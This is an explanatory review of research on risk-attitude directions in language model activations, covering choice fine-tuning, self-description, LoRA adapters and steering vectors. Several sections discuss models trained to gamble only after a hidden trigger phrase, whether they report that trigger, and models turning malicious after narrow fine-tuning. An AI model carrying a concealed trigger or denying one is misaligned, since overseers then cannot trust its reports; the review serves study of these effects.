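# Activation directions for risk attitude and how fine-tuning on narrow choices shifts them

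## Risk attitude, impatience and directions in a model's activations

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. To do this, it turns each token it reads into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers have found that some properties of a text, such as its sentiment, seem to vary along a single direction in the space of activations. A direction for risk attitude would be one along which a model's inclination to gamble or play safe varies. Much of the interest in such a direction comes from an odd result about fine-tuning, which is the further training of an already trained model on a small set of examples.

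### The finding

In *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on examples that showed only which option to pick (choice fine-tuning, for short). Owain Evans, the senior author, explained in an interview with Filan (2025) that every question had a riskier and a less risky option, and the example answer was always the riskier one. The stakes varied, with choices such as $50 for sure or a 50% chance of $100, and a small house for sure or a 50% chance of a big one. No example described the model as risk-loving, and words like "risk" did not occur in the data, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). When the researchers then asked the model to describe itself, without presenting a gamble, it called its way of deciding "bold" and "risk-seeking". Other models learned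 to take the safe option, and a parallel condition dealt with short-sighted choices between a small reward soon and a larger one later.

The *Interim research report mechanisms of awareness*, a reproduction on Google's Gemma 3 12B, reports a dataset of only 288 questions. In one, the model has to choose between posting a meme that will certainly get 100 likes and posting one that could get 1,000 likes or none. After training on 80% of the questions, the model picked the intended option on about 97% of the rest. Its answers to ten questions about its own attitude to risk shifted to match.

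The meme question is a slightly awkward test of risk attitude because it doesn't give the odds. At even odds, the gamble averages 500 likes, five times as many as the safe post, so even someone with no taste for risk would take it. The two posts have the same average only if the chance of success is near 10%. A model could therefore learn part of the "risky" pattern by choosing the higher average, though it couldn't do so from the $50 question.

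Other groups have found similar results. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, trained the smaller Gemma-2-9B on risky economic decisions. They then asked it whether it preferred risk or safety, which way it thought its training had pushed it, and where it stood between 0 (completely risk-averse) and 100 (completely risk-seeking). They classified every held-out answer as matching the trained behaviour. Cocola (2025) returned to GPT-4o, trained risk-seeking and risk-averse versions, and sampled 100 one-word self-reports from each; "bold" was again one of the most frequent answers. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, also reproduced the effect on Gemma 3 12B, but they used the same model, task and layer as the interim report, so the two should probably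 count as one reproduction.

Researchers disagree about how much self-knowledge this involves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the result as requiring privileged access to the model's own internals. Evans was more cautious. Another model that read the training data could also work out that a model trained on it would be a risk-taker, and he told Filan that "we don't really know" whether the trained model does anything more introspective than that.

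After training on risky choices alone, the model tended to describe "my friend Alice", about whom it knew nothing, as a risk-taker too. This suggests that its self-description is only loosely about itself, and is roughly what one would expect if training had changed how the model writes about people in general. When the training examples also showed how other people choose, however, the model distinguished itself from them and could call itself risk-taking and Alice cautious.

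Models report the conditions on their behaviour less reliably. Betley and colleagues trained some models to gamble only when the prompt opened with a greeting, then asked them whether their behaviour depended on some incidental feature of the prompt. On average, these models gave "yes" a higher probability than control models did, but results varied between training runs, and Evans called their robustness very unclear. The interim research report found the reverse on Gemma 3 12B, where the original model and a control reported such a trigger more often than the models that had one.

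Models also describe themselves poorly in general. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models how often they would give in to pushback, misuse a tool and so on across nine evaluations, and the answers correlated with measured behaviour at only r = +0.04. Models do better at reporting preferences they have just acquired in training. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), GPT-4o learned from examples to weigh the attributes of options by randomly chosen amounts, and the weights it then reported correlated at r = .54 with those that guided its choices. The untrained model's reports correlated with those same weights at .10. Something in fine-tuning on choices seems to make the new preference available when the model answers other kinds of question, which needs explaining.

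### Risk attitude and impatience as quantities

In economics, risk attitude is how far an agent prefers or avoids an uncertain option compared with a sure one of equal expected value (the average payoff, weighted by probability). For example, a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing has an expected value of $50. The sure sum an agent finds exactly as good as the flip is called the certainty equivalent. An agent with a certainty equivalent of $30 is risk-averse, one with $70 is risk-seeking, and one with $50 is risk-neutral.

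The usual theory behind this gives the agent a utility function u, which turns money into how much the agent values it. The certainty equivalent CE of a gamble with payoffs x₁, x₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, … then satisfies

u(CE) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

If u is the square root, the flip has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. Since 5 is the square root of 25, the certainty equivalent is $25. If u is the square, the expected utility is 5,000 and the certainty equivalent is about $71.

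*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) found that GPT-4o's certainty equivalents were identical or close to those of a risk-neutral agent for nearly all the gambles tested, with slight risk aversion when gambles mixed gains and losses. Choice fine-tuning teaches a rule far from this starting point, which is to take the riskier option every time. An agent that always followed this rule would refuse a sure $99 for a coin flip at $100, which almost no human gambler would do. Counting risky choices at fixed stakes can't show whether a fine-tuned model goes that far, because that depends on how it answers as the sure sum rises. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) uses a finer profile that records where a model sits relative to risk neutrality, whether it moves between risk aversion and risk seeking across domains, and how gradually its choices switch around the certainty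 equivalent.

Impatience is a preference for smaller, sooner rewards over larger, later ones. An agent with a yearly discount rate r values a sum X due in t years at X/(1 + r)^t today. If the agent can have $100 today or $120 in a year, it is indifferent at r = 20%, since 120/1.2 = 100. At 30%, the $120 is worth about $92 today, so the agent takes the $100. At 5%, it is worth about $114, so the agent waits.

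Experiments on language models often use a cruder measure of impatience than a discount rate. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026), questions from the Myopic Reward dataset offer a smaller immediate reward and a larger delayed one, and an answer scores 1 if it picks the option labelled myopic and 0 otherwise. The average score is the share of impatient choices. It depends on the sums and delays in the questions, so figures from two studies may not be comparable. Impatience can also be hard to distinguish from risk attitude, because a payment promised for next year may never arrive, and an agent that simply dislikes uncertainty has a reason to take the money now.

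### Where training acts inside a model

To ask what changed in a fine-tuned model, one has to look at how it computes. The models discussed here consist of a stack of layers, 48 of them in Gemma 3 12B. Each token has a running vector, usually a few thousand numbers long, that passes up through the stack. Engineers call this vector the residual stream. Every layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back:

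new h = h + (output of attention) + (output of the MLP block)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) block processes each token separately, passing its vector through large matrices with a simple nonlinear step between them. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for each possible next token. Every layer adds its output to the same running sum, so that output stays available to later layers unless something cancels it.

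Many of the experiments fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If W is a frozen matrix with d rows and k columns, and x its input, the adapted layer computes

(W + (α/r)·BA)x

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a fixed scale. Only A and B change in training. The rank r can be very small. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000, full fine-tuning would adjust 16 million numbers, and LoRA at rank 1 adjusts 8,000.

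In a rank-1 adapter, B is a single column b and A a single row a, so the adapter's contribution is α(a·x)b. This contribution always lies along b, and the input x determines only its size and sign. If a·x also hardly varies from token to token, training has in effect added one fixed vector, which is close to what Wang and colleagues report for risky choices.

Researchers can directly measure how any training method changes a model's activations by running the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and subtracting the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's. The difference is called the fine-tuning shift. Measuring it requires access to the model's internals, which OpenAI does not give outsiders for GPT-4o, the model in which the finding became known. Independent researchers therefore look for the finding's cause in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

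### Finding a direction and using it

A direction is a vector of length 1 in the space of activations. The simplest way to find one is to take the difference between two averages. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, describe the procedure for properties such as sentiment: write pairs of texts that differ mainly in the property (they used 100 per property), record the residual stream at the last token of each, and compute

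s = (1/N) · Σ [a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)]

where a(xᵢ⁺) is the activation for the text that has the property, a(xᵢ⁻) the activation for its counterpart, and N the number of pairs. For risk attitude the pairs could be the same gamble followed by the risky answer and by the safe one. Dividing s by its length gives the direction v.

The alternative is a probe, a linear classifier or regression that predicts the property from the activations h. It fits a weight vector w and a constant k so that w·h + k predicts, for example, whether the model is about to choose the gamble. The direction is w scaled to length 1. This direction can differ from the difference of averages, which reflects only how far apart the groups are on average. A probe is fitted to separate the groups as well as possible, so it may give little weight to an axis on which the groups differ but individual texts also vary widely. A good fit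 shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

To steer a model, one adds a multiple of the direction to its activations while it runs:

h becomes h + c·v

To ablate the direction, one removes the part of the activations that lies along it:

h becomes h − (h·v)v

A two-dimensional example shows what steering and ablation do. Let v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and let h = (3, 1). The component of h along v is h·v = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Steering with c = 2 gives (3 + 1.2, 1 + 1.6) = (4.2, 2.6), whose component along v is 4.6, or 2 more than before. Anything at right angles to v is unchanged. Ablation subtracts 2.6·v = (1.56, 2.08) and leaves (1.44, −1.08), whose component along v is 0. If v carries the model's risk attitude, steering should make the model bolder (or more cautious, with c negative), and ablation should leave no information about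 risk attitude at that point for later layers to use.

Braun and colleagues multiplied s by values of c from −5 to 5, without first rescaling s to length 1. When c was above about 2 or below about −2, their models began to make up facts that fitted the target property, and then to repeat themselves. A large behavioural effect at high strength may therefore be weak evidence about risk attitude, so a fair test also checks that the model still writes coherent text.

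Two directions can be compared by their cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The vector (4, 3) has length 5, so its cosine similarity with v is (2.4 + 2.4)/5 = 0.96, and the two point in nearly the same direction. For (−0.8, 0.6) it is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. Values in between are easy to misread. A similarity of 0.5 is far beyond chance for vectors with 4,000 entries, since two random ones typically have a cosine with an absolute value of only about 0.016. But it corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and only a quarter of either vector's squared length lies along the other.

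### The question and three answers to it

When training on choices changes both what a model picks and how it describes itself, does a single direction that represented risk attitude before the training produce both changes, and does it also produce them in other domains? Most of the direct evidence comes from a few 2025 and 2026 studies of open-weight models with about 4 to 32 billion parameters, so applying any answer to much larger models is extrapolation.

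The shared-direction view is that choice fine-tuning pushes the model along one general risk direction that the original model already used for many purposes. Wang and colleagues suggest this in what they call a "fuzzy hypothesis". The separate-directions view is that different tasks and kinds of answer depend on different directions. This would fit the finding of *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) that a steering vector can make a model call itself a risk-taker while leaving its actual gambles mostly unchanged. The broad-character view is that training shifts a whole persona, of which risk attitude is only a part. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI researchers give a similar explanation for why models trained on insecure code or bad medical advice turn malicious on unrelated questions.

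## The case for one shared direction: what training on risky choices adds to a model

The shared-direction view rests mainly on one set of experiments with Gemma 3 12B. The researchers first described them in the *Interim Research Report*, posted on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research, and then in the July 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues. Both use the same model and dataset, but the forum report uses LoRA of rank 4 and the paper uses rank 64. They also inspect the trained adapters on different texts.

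The paper treats risk attitude as one case of out-of-context reasoning, in which a fine-tuned model uses what its training examples had in common to answer questions unlike any of them. In another case, the model learns the distances between an anonymous "City 12345" and various known cities, and can then name the city. Wang and colleagues argue that in many such cases, fine-tuning simply adds nearly the same vector to the activations whatever the text, and this vector pushes the model towards a general concept.

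### Training one layer is enough

The researchers trained one copy of the model on the risky answers to the 288 questions and another on the safe ones. They randomised whether A or B was the risky option, so a model couldn't succeed just by preferring one letter.

To find out which layers had to change, they trained adapters on all layers at once and then on each layer separately. In the rank-4 experiments, an adapter on any single layer from about 18 to 28 matched the 97% accuracy that the all-layer adapter reached on held-out questions. The one-layer adapters did slightly worse on the ten questions about the model's own attitude to risk, though the ones in the middle layers came close.

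Wang and colleagues put their rank-64 adapters only on the MLP blocks. Their all-layer version changed three matrices in every block, while their one-layer version changed only one block's "down projection", the matrix that produces the block's output. On the self-description test, the one-layer version did as well as the all-layer version when placed between layers 20 and 30, and did best at about layer 22.

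When only layer 22 has an adapter, fine-tuning leaves every layer above it unchanged. Those layers turn the adapter's output into both a preference for the gamble and a bolder self-description, so the original model must already have been able to act on such a signal. This doesn't show that the same part of the model handles both kinds of answer.

One-layer training may also differ from ordinary fine-tuning in more than size. On the city task, and on one where the model had to work out the function 3x + 2 from examples, all-layer adapters almost completely failed to generalise, while one-layer adapters succeeded to some degree. Wang and colleagues think the smaller adapters probably avoided overfitting. If so, training only one layer makes the model more likely to learn a general solution, which the shared-direction view depends on.

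Gemma's inner scores are available, so the researchers measured its self-description by the difference between the scores of the risky and safe answers instead of counting which answer it gave. This is more precise, but the difference can change a lot without changing the answer. In the forum experiments, they also left out the usual chat formatting, because with it the model tended to reply that it was a language model and had no personality.

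### The same vector on every text

An adapter computes its contribution from its input, so it could add something different at every token. Its contributions can span up to four dimensions at rank 4 and sixty-four at rank 64. For the *Interim Research Report*, the researchers ran a roughly 90-token passage about poetry through the original model and the safety-trained one, and subtracted the outputs of the MLP block at layer 22. Apart from the first token, the differences at every pair of tokens had a cosine similarity close to 1.

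Wang and colleagues repeated the test with their larger adapters. They took the last 20 tokens of a passage about Nelson chasing the French and Spanish fleet and the last 20 of a training question, which gave 40 vectors and 780 pairs. Almost all the cosine similarities had an absolute value close to 1. The vectors therefore lay essentially along one dimension, even for the naval passage, although the adapter had room for 64.

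These figures don't quite show that the adapter adds a constant vector. Cosine similarity ignores length, and its absolute value also ignores sign, so the paper's histogram would look the same if the adapter added a long vector at one token and a short one in the opposite direction at the next. Wang and colleagues allow for this when they write that the adapter has learned "to (conditionally) add a vector along a single direction". The forum report gives signed similarities, which show that the vectors pointed the same way, at least on the poetry passage.

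A stronger test is to remove the adapter and add one fixed vector instead. Wang and colleagues extracted this vector either by scaling the adapter's contributions to length 1 and averaging them, or by taking their first principal component, the axis along which they vary most. In both cases they set the vector's length from the adapter's average contribution along the extracted direction. In the function task, which they report in detail, the extracted vectors matched the adapters in early layers but gave more variable results and generalised less well. An adapter therefore seems close, but not identical, to a fixed vector.

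To see what the vector might mean, the researchers compared it with the unembedding matrix, the last matrix in the model, which has one row for each token the model can produce. In the forum experiments, the rows closest to the safe vector included those for " cautious", " limiting" and " reduction", along with Chinese and Japanese words for "lower" or "decrease". The rows pointing furthest away from it included those for " thrilling" and " exhilarating". The paper's version of the safe vector gave a similar list, though "clarinet" was in tenth place.

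The similarities were small, at 0.08 to 0.10 for the top ten in the forum report. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of roughly 262,000 tokens, and among that many random vectors with about 4,000 entries each, the closest to any given vector would typically have a cosine of about 0.07. The size of the similarities is therefore weak evidence. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the closest words sharing a meaning across several languages and the furthest ones meaning the opposite. Wang and colleagues also checked the top ten tokens by hand for layers 20 to 29, and found that the share related to risk or safety fell at roughly the same layers as the adapters' accuracy. For the city task, they found nothing readable.

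Finally, the researchers replaced LoRA with a single trained vector. They froze the model and added the vector to the output of the MLP block at the last token before the answer. They chose the MLP output because the residual stream there has a norm of more than 3,000, and training was more stable with smaller numbers. At layer 22, the trained vector picked the intended option on held-out questions more often than the rank-4 adapter did. In the paper's comparison, trained vectors matched or outperformed the rank-64 adapters on the self-description test, though in the forum experiments the trained vector's cosine similarity with the adapter's vector was only about 0.5.

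That result also counts against the explanation that the adapter's vector lies near " cautious" and just makes the model more likely to produce that word, whatever the question. The tokens nearest to the trained vector were mostly junk, such as "JDBC" and "titleImageUrl", yet trained vectors still changed how the model described itself. Making one word more likely can't explain the model's choices either, since it gives those answers as a single letter.

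Wang and colleagues hypothesize that LoRA and direct training both push the activations towards a general representation that the original model already had. This would make the model more cautious in its choices and its self-descriptions, because both depend on that representation.

### When the vector changes an answer

A little calculus shows what this hypothesis requires. Let G(h) be the gap between the model's score for the risky answer and its score for the safe one, written as a function of the activations h at the place where the adapter acts. For a small change δ in the activations,

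G(h + δ) ≈ G(h) + g·δ

where g is the gradient, the list of rates at which the gap grows as each entry of h increases. The adapter adds δ = BAx, with the fixed scale α/r absorbed into B. If BAx is about c·v for every input x, then

change in the gap ≈ c(g·v)

Training fixes c and v, so they are the same for every prompt. The gradient g differs from prompt to prompt, and it depends on how the layers above the adapter process that prompt. Whether the training carries over to a new question therefore comes down to g·v. (This is the formula for a vector added at one token. A LoRA adapter acts at every token, so its effect is a sum of such terms, one for each.)

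Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 2, and someone asks the model whether it prefers risk or safety. Before training, the gap is −1.5. If "risk" and "safety" are the only two answers, the model answers "risk" with probability 1/(1 + e^1.5), or about 18%. If the gradient on this prompt is g = (0.5, 1), then g·v = 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1, and training raises the gap by 2 × 1.1 = 2.2, to 0.7. The probability of "risk" is now about 67%, although no training example asked the model to describe itself.

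Now suppose the question is whether a patient should take an established drug or an experimental one. The gap again starts at −1.5, but the gradient is g = (0.8, −0.6). Here g·v = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the gap doesn't change and the model still recommends the experimental drug 18% of the time. A push of the same size along (0.8, −0.6) would raise the gap by 2, because the answer to this question depends on a different direction from the one learned in training.

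The shared-direction view predicts that g·v is well above zero for nearly all questions about risk, while the separate-directions view predicts many exceptions. The near-constancy of BAx is compatible with both views, because the adapter can add nearly the same vector whatever the input and the rest of the model may still respond to that vector differently on different questions.

Researchers can estimate g·v by adding a vector at several strengths and measuring the gap. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses a similar measure, the slope of the average gap between two answers as the strength increases. An average can hide differences between prompts. Earlier researchers had found that one vector could work well on some prompts in Llama 2-7B-Chat and have no effect, or even the opposite effect, on others. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering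 Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) examined the same model with 36 sets of two-option questions about behaviour and personality. He found that steering was more reliable for behaviours where the vector clearly separated the activations of examples with the behaviour from those without it. Where steering failed, he suspects that a single straight direction poorly approximated how the model represented the behaviour.

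The best argument for the shared-direction view probably comes from the same formula. Each training example rewards the model for a larger gap on that example, and the quickest way to enlarge the gap is to move the activations along that example's own gradient. A vector trained only on choices is therefore roughly a weighted sum of the gradients for choices, though not exactly, because the gradients shift during training and the training algorithm rescales them. Training does not reward the vector for changing self-descriptions. If they change anyway, and in the matching direction, then their gradients must overlap with those for choices, and this overlap comes from the original model.

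The overlap g·v does not have to be large, because a modest one is enough to flip an answer when c is large enough. The transfer therefore shows that choices and self-descriptions have something in common inside the model, but not that both depend on one direction for risk attitude.

### How a constant vector can have conditional effects

A fixed vector can make a model take gambles, which may seem odd because the vector contains no information about the question. The researchers randomised the letters, so the risky answer is A in some questions and B in others. A vector that simply raised the score of B would be wrong half the time, so the vector has to make the model answer A or B depending on the question.

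The later layers supply the information about which option is the gamble. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that adding a fixed vector is equivalent to changing a layer's bias. A constant bias can have very different effects on different prompts once it passes through a nonlinear step. For example, a simplified neuron might output its input if this is positive and 0 otherwise. If the vector adds 1 to the input, a prompt that gave an input of 0.5 now produces an output of 1.5 instead of 0.5, while a prompt that gave −2 still produces 0 because the new input is −1. If one group of neurons responds when the gamble is option A and another when it is option B, the same vector can strengthen whichever group the prompt has already activated.

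Wang and colleagues also tried a harder case, training the model to gamble when the prompt contained a trigger phrase and to play safe otherwise. A single trained vector could also produce this behavior, even though they added it at the last token whether or not the trigger was there. They report an accuracy of about 100% on new examples of the same kind.

They think attention is responsible. At each token, an attention head computes a query vector q, and for each earlier token j a key kⱼ and a value vector. It then adds up the values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the query. If the steering vector changes the query by u, the weight on token i relative to token j is multiplied by

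exp(u·(kᵢ − kⱼ)/√d)

where d is the length of the query. *DISCO* (2025) contains a proof of this general point, that a change to the query moves attention towards tokens whose keys line up with the change. If all the keys match u equally well, nothing happens.

For example, if a head spreads its attention evenly over 20 tokens, each gets 5%. If the steering vector then adds 3 to the trigger token's score and nothing to the others, the trigger's share rises to e³/(e³ + 19), or about 51%. If the value vector at that token points in the risk direction, the head pushes the model towards the gamble. Without the trigger, no key matches, so attention stays the same and the model chooses the safe option.

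The researchers tested part of this account by restoring the original model's queries at the last token while keeping the steering vector in place. When they did this in all layers, the trigger stopped working, so the vector needs to change the queries for the trigger to work. They offer the other part, that the values at the trigger token line up with the risk direction, only as a possible explanation.

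Image generators provide better evidence that fixed vectors can work in this way. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) studied models that other groups had improved by reinforcement learning, for instance at drawing requested words. They froze the original models and added the same vectors for every prompt. This recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the improvement on six image models, even though the requested words changed each time. When they gave the image tokens in one of the original models the text tokens' unsteered keys and values, most of the gain disappeared. Here too, a constant vector became specific to the prompt largely through attention. The result supports the mechanism but has no bearing on risk attitude, because these models generate images.

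The account also predicts that a fixed vector should do worse near a model's output, where few layers remain to combine it with the prompt. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, found this in language models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding. One fixed vector in each chosen layer recovered over 85% of the gains on most tasks, but vectors near the output did poorly. Letting the strength of these vectors vary with the token helped more than an equally large constant adjustment. The weakness of fixed vectors near the output may partly explain why Gemma's risky choices responded best to training in the middle layers.

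The model didn't learn to report the trigger. The larger adapters in the paper failed at this, as those in the forum experiments had, and their test accuracy was below the original model's. The researchers thought the cause might be bad luck, the small size of Gemma 3 12B or a bug. Their experiment also differed from the one by Betley and colleagues, in which the models behaved normally when the trigger was absent instead of playing safe, so the researchers tried that version too. The models with a trigger then reported it about as often as the original model did, which made a bug unlikely but still didn't reproduce Betley and colleagues' finding.

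A commenter on the *Interim Research Report*, who evidently worked on the original experiment, suggested another explanation. Admitting to a hidden trigger sounds unsafe, so a model trained to make safe choices might deny having one for that reason alone. In the formula, g·v could be far from zero on a question about triggers even if the answer reflected no knowledge of them. The commenter thought that models trained on short-sighted choices might make a cleaner test.

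The failure is only weak evidence against the shared-direction view. A push along a risk direction can make the later layers favor risky choices, but there is no obvious reason why it should do so only after a particular phrase. LoRA adapters also failed the test, so the use of a fixed vector can't be the only cause. But the failure does limit what the view explains. If Betley and colleagues' finding holds up in larger models, something besides one risk direction must be behind it.

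### Choices and self-descriptions respond at similar layers

If a model had a separate mechanism for describing itself, one might expect it to sit in different layers from the mechanism for making choices. To look for such a difference, the *Interim Research Report* used four sets of ten questions. The first asked about the model's own attitude to risk. The second contained the same questions without the word "you", so that they no longer seemed to call for self-knowledge. The third asked for a choice between a risky and a safe option in an unfamiliar format, and the fourth came from the held-out training questions.

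The researchers then added the averaged vector from the layer-22 adapter to the residual stream at each of the 48 layers in turn, at 24 strengths from −2.048 to 2.048. For every question and layer, they recorded the largest change in the gap with the strength kept below a limit. All four sets of questions responded at roughly the same layers. The self-description questions perhaps responded at slightly later layers, but so did the questions without "you" and those in the unfamiliar format, so the difference may have come from the wording of the training questions. Removing "you" changed little. They concluded that the logic for self-description didn't seem to be in a different MLP from the logic for choices.

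Another commenter objected that a different explanation fit the data equally well. Fine-tuning might change the model's behaviour and, to a lesser extent, its awareness of that behaviour, and the vector might carry both changes in those proportions. Adding it would then move both kinds of answer in the same direction, with a weaker effect on self-descriptions, as the plots showed. The commenter also doubted that removing "you" achieved much, since "which is better, safety or risk?" is almost the same question as "which do you prefer?"

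The reply accepted that the evidence wasn't conclusive and said that only the pattern across layers is meaningful, not the size of the effect in each set, because the two sets have completely different questions. This seems right, but it limits what the comparison can show. Two mechanisms that use different directions in the same layers would produce the same pattern. The vector used in the sweep came from an adapter trained on choices, so the sweep couldn't reveal a direction that affects only self-descriptions. With ten questions in each set, a small difference between layers would be hard to detect.

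### Other models and ordinary fine-tuning

Almost all the results so far come from Gemma 3 12B. Bozoukov and colleagues provide a partial check on the older Gemma-2-9B. A rank-1 adapter on a single MLP block, at layer 19, was enough to make all of the model's self-descriptions match its training, as did rank-32 adapters on all layers. Replacing the rank-1 adapter with a fixed vector gave the same result, whether they extracted the vector from the adapter's effect or trained it directly.

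This makes it less likely that the first result was a quirk of one model, though both models belong to Google's Gemma family. A rank-1 adapter can write along only one direction, so the experiment could not have shown the collapse from 64 dimensions to one that Wang and colleagues saw, and it isn't independent evidence that training settles on one direction. It shows that one direction is enough, but not whether a less restricted model would use only one.

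A related doubt applies to the cosine similarities, which come from adapters on a single layer. When every layer has an adapter, the later ones receive activations that the earlier ones have already changed, and their combined effect could vary much more from text to text. Fine-tuning for practical use usually changes many layers, so the finding may not extend to it.

The best indirect evidence comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they measured how fine-tuning shifted the middle layer's activations and averaged the shift over 10,000 unrelated texts, separately for each of the first five tokens. One was a Qwen2.5 7B model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. When the researchers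 translated its average shift into words, they got "stocks", "options" and "investments". When they added the shift to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began to recommend high-growth stocks.

So a large constant component isn't unique to the choice experiments. However, an average over thousands of texts shows only that the shift has a common part, and the rest could still differ between texts. The words for the financial model also reflect its subject matter at least as much as a taste for risk. Fine-tuning on 288 questions, all about choosing between two options, might leave a similar mixture of attitude and topic.

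Minder and colleagues think the constant part is a form of overfitting. All the examples in a narrow dataset share some feature, so a model can do better on them by representing that feature all the time. In three models trained on false facts, they replaced the constant part with the original model's activations. All three got worse at predicting their training data, and two got better at predicting unrelated text. Mixing in ordinary text at a tenth of the volume of the training data weakened the traces considerably, although in some cases the model then learned less of what it was meant to. Ordinary chat training, which uses much more varied examples, left few or no traces.

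Cai and colleagues found a similar limit. Their fixed vectors could reproduce what reinforcement learning had added to a model, but were much worse at imitating models that had been trained in other ways and behaved less like the original. As the difference in behaviour grew, full fine-tuning worked best, followed by LoRA and then fixed vectors. Training Gemma on about 230 one-letter answers probably changes it little enough for a single vector to capture the change. A single vector might not be enough for a model that learned its attitude to risk from long and varied conversations, and the experiments with one-letter answers can't rule this out.

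## Steering a model's risk attitude without training it

If a model has a general risk direction before fine-tuning, researchers should be able to find it using one kind of question and then use it to change the model's answers to quite different kinds. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) tried this in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* with Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They measured the model's preferences among lotteries and looked for a direction in its activations that predicted them. They then added that direction to the activations while the model chose between gambles, rated real-world dangers and completed sentences.

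### Sampling preferences from 3,000 choices

Every lottery could pay $0, $50 or $100, and only the probabilities differed. The researchers showed the model two lotteries at a time, and it answered A or B. They kept the lottery it chose, replaced the other with a new one and asked again, until the model had made 3,000 choices. They drew the new lottery's probabilities at random, with every combination equally likely, and shuffled the order of the two lotteries. The prompt did not include earlier choices.

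This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for sampling from a distribution that nobody can write down directly. The distribution here is the model's preference over gambles. Suppose each gamble z has an attractiveness π(z), and that when z is the current gamble and z′ the new one, the model switches to z′ with probability

π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′))

If z is three times as attractive as z′, the model switches from z to z′ a quarter of the time and from z′ to z three quarters of the time. The chain balances, with equally many moves each way, when it spends three times as long at z as at z′, because 3 × ¼ = 1 × ¾. So if the model's choices roughly follow this rule, how often a gamble appears among the winners measures how attractive the model finds it.

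The researchers smoothed the results into a map covering all possible mixtures of the three payoffs. On such a map, equally good gambles form straight parallel lines under expected utility theory and lines that fan out under prospect theory, the best-known description of how people actually choose. Gemma's map resembled neither, so a single utility curve like the one described earlier may not capture its preferences well.

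### From preferences to a steering vector

Next, the researchers showed the model each gamble on its own, asked for one word on how much it appealed, and recorded the activations. They then fitted a probe by Lasso regression, which chooses w and k to minimise

Σ (yᵢ − k − w·hᵢ)² + λ Σ |wⱼ|

Here yᵢ is the attractiveness of gamble i according to the sampling, hᵢ is the model's activation for that gamble, and λ, set to 10, is the size of the penalty on large weights. Programs differ in how they scale the first sum. Gemma-2-9B's residual stream has 3,584 entries, more than the number of gambles in the chain, so without a penalty many sets of weights could fit the data perfectly. The penalty sets many of the weights to exactly zero. The remaining weights, scaled to length 1, became the steering vector for that layer.

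For comparison, they built two other vectors. For the first, they asked the model for its certainty equivalents, the most it would pay to play each gamble if it started with $100, and ran the same regression on those prices. For the second, they took 20 words such as "danger", "gamble" and "peril" and 19 such as "safety" and "guarantee", and computed the average difference in activations between the two groups.

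None of these recipes isolates risk attitude. A sure $50 and a coin flip for $100 differ only in risk, but anyone who prefers more money to less would choose a sure $100 over both. The sampling and the prices both reflect this preference for more money, so the regressions may have found a direction for how good a gamble is rather than for how much the model minds risk. A cleaner regression would use only gambles with the same average payoff, such as those where $0 and $100 are equally likely. Most of the risk words in the word lists describe danger rather than a willingness to face it, and the lists also put "loss" with risk and "gain" with safety.

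### What the vectors changed

The test of choices used four gambles from research on human decisions. In one, the model chose between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a sure $3,000. In another, it chose between a 5% chance of $100 and a sure $5. The other two replaced the gains with losses of the same size. People tend to take the sure $3,000 but gamble to avoid a sure loss of $3,000. When the probability is small, they tend to gamble for the gain but accept the sure loss.

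Zhu and colleagues multiplied each vector by values between −900 and 900, added the result at every token, and compared the probabilities of the answers A and B. For both vectors derived from preferences, positive multipliers made the model choose the risky option more often, and negative ones made it more cautious. The vector derived from words had little effect.

| Vector | Effect on choices | Best layer for choices | Best layer for ratings | Best layer for ratings in the 2B model |
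|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled choices | Clear | 39 | 8 | 15 |
| Certainty equivalents | Clear | 39 | 28 | 15 |
| Risk and safety words | Weak | 41 | 2 | 3 |

The evidence that steering changes choices is weaker than it looks. The researchers picked the best layer for each vector using the same four gambles on which they reported its effect, which tends to exaggerate the effect. They also reported no comparison with random vectors of the same length. And because they rescaled the probabilities of A and B to add up to 1, their measure would not show whether steering had made the model far more likely to write something other than A or B.

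The position of the best layers is another reason for doubt. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, so a vector added at layer 39 leaves very few layers for working out which option is the gamble. The paper's sample prompt lists the gamble as option A and the sure sum as option B. If all four test prompts used this order, a vector that favoured the letter A would look like one that favours risk.

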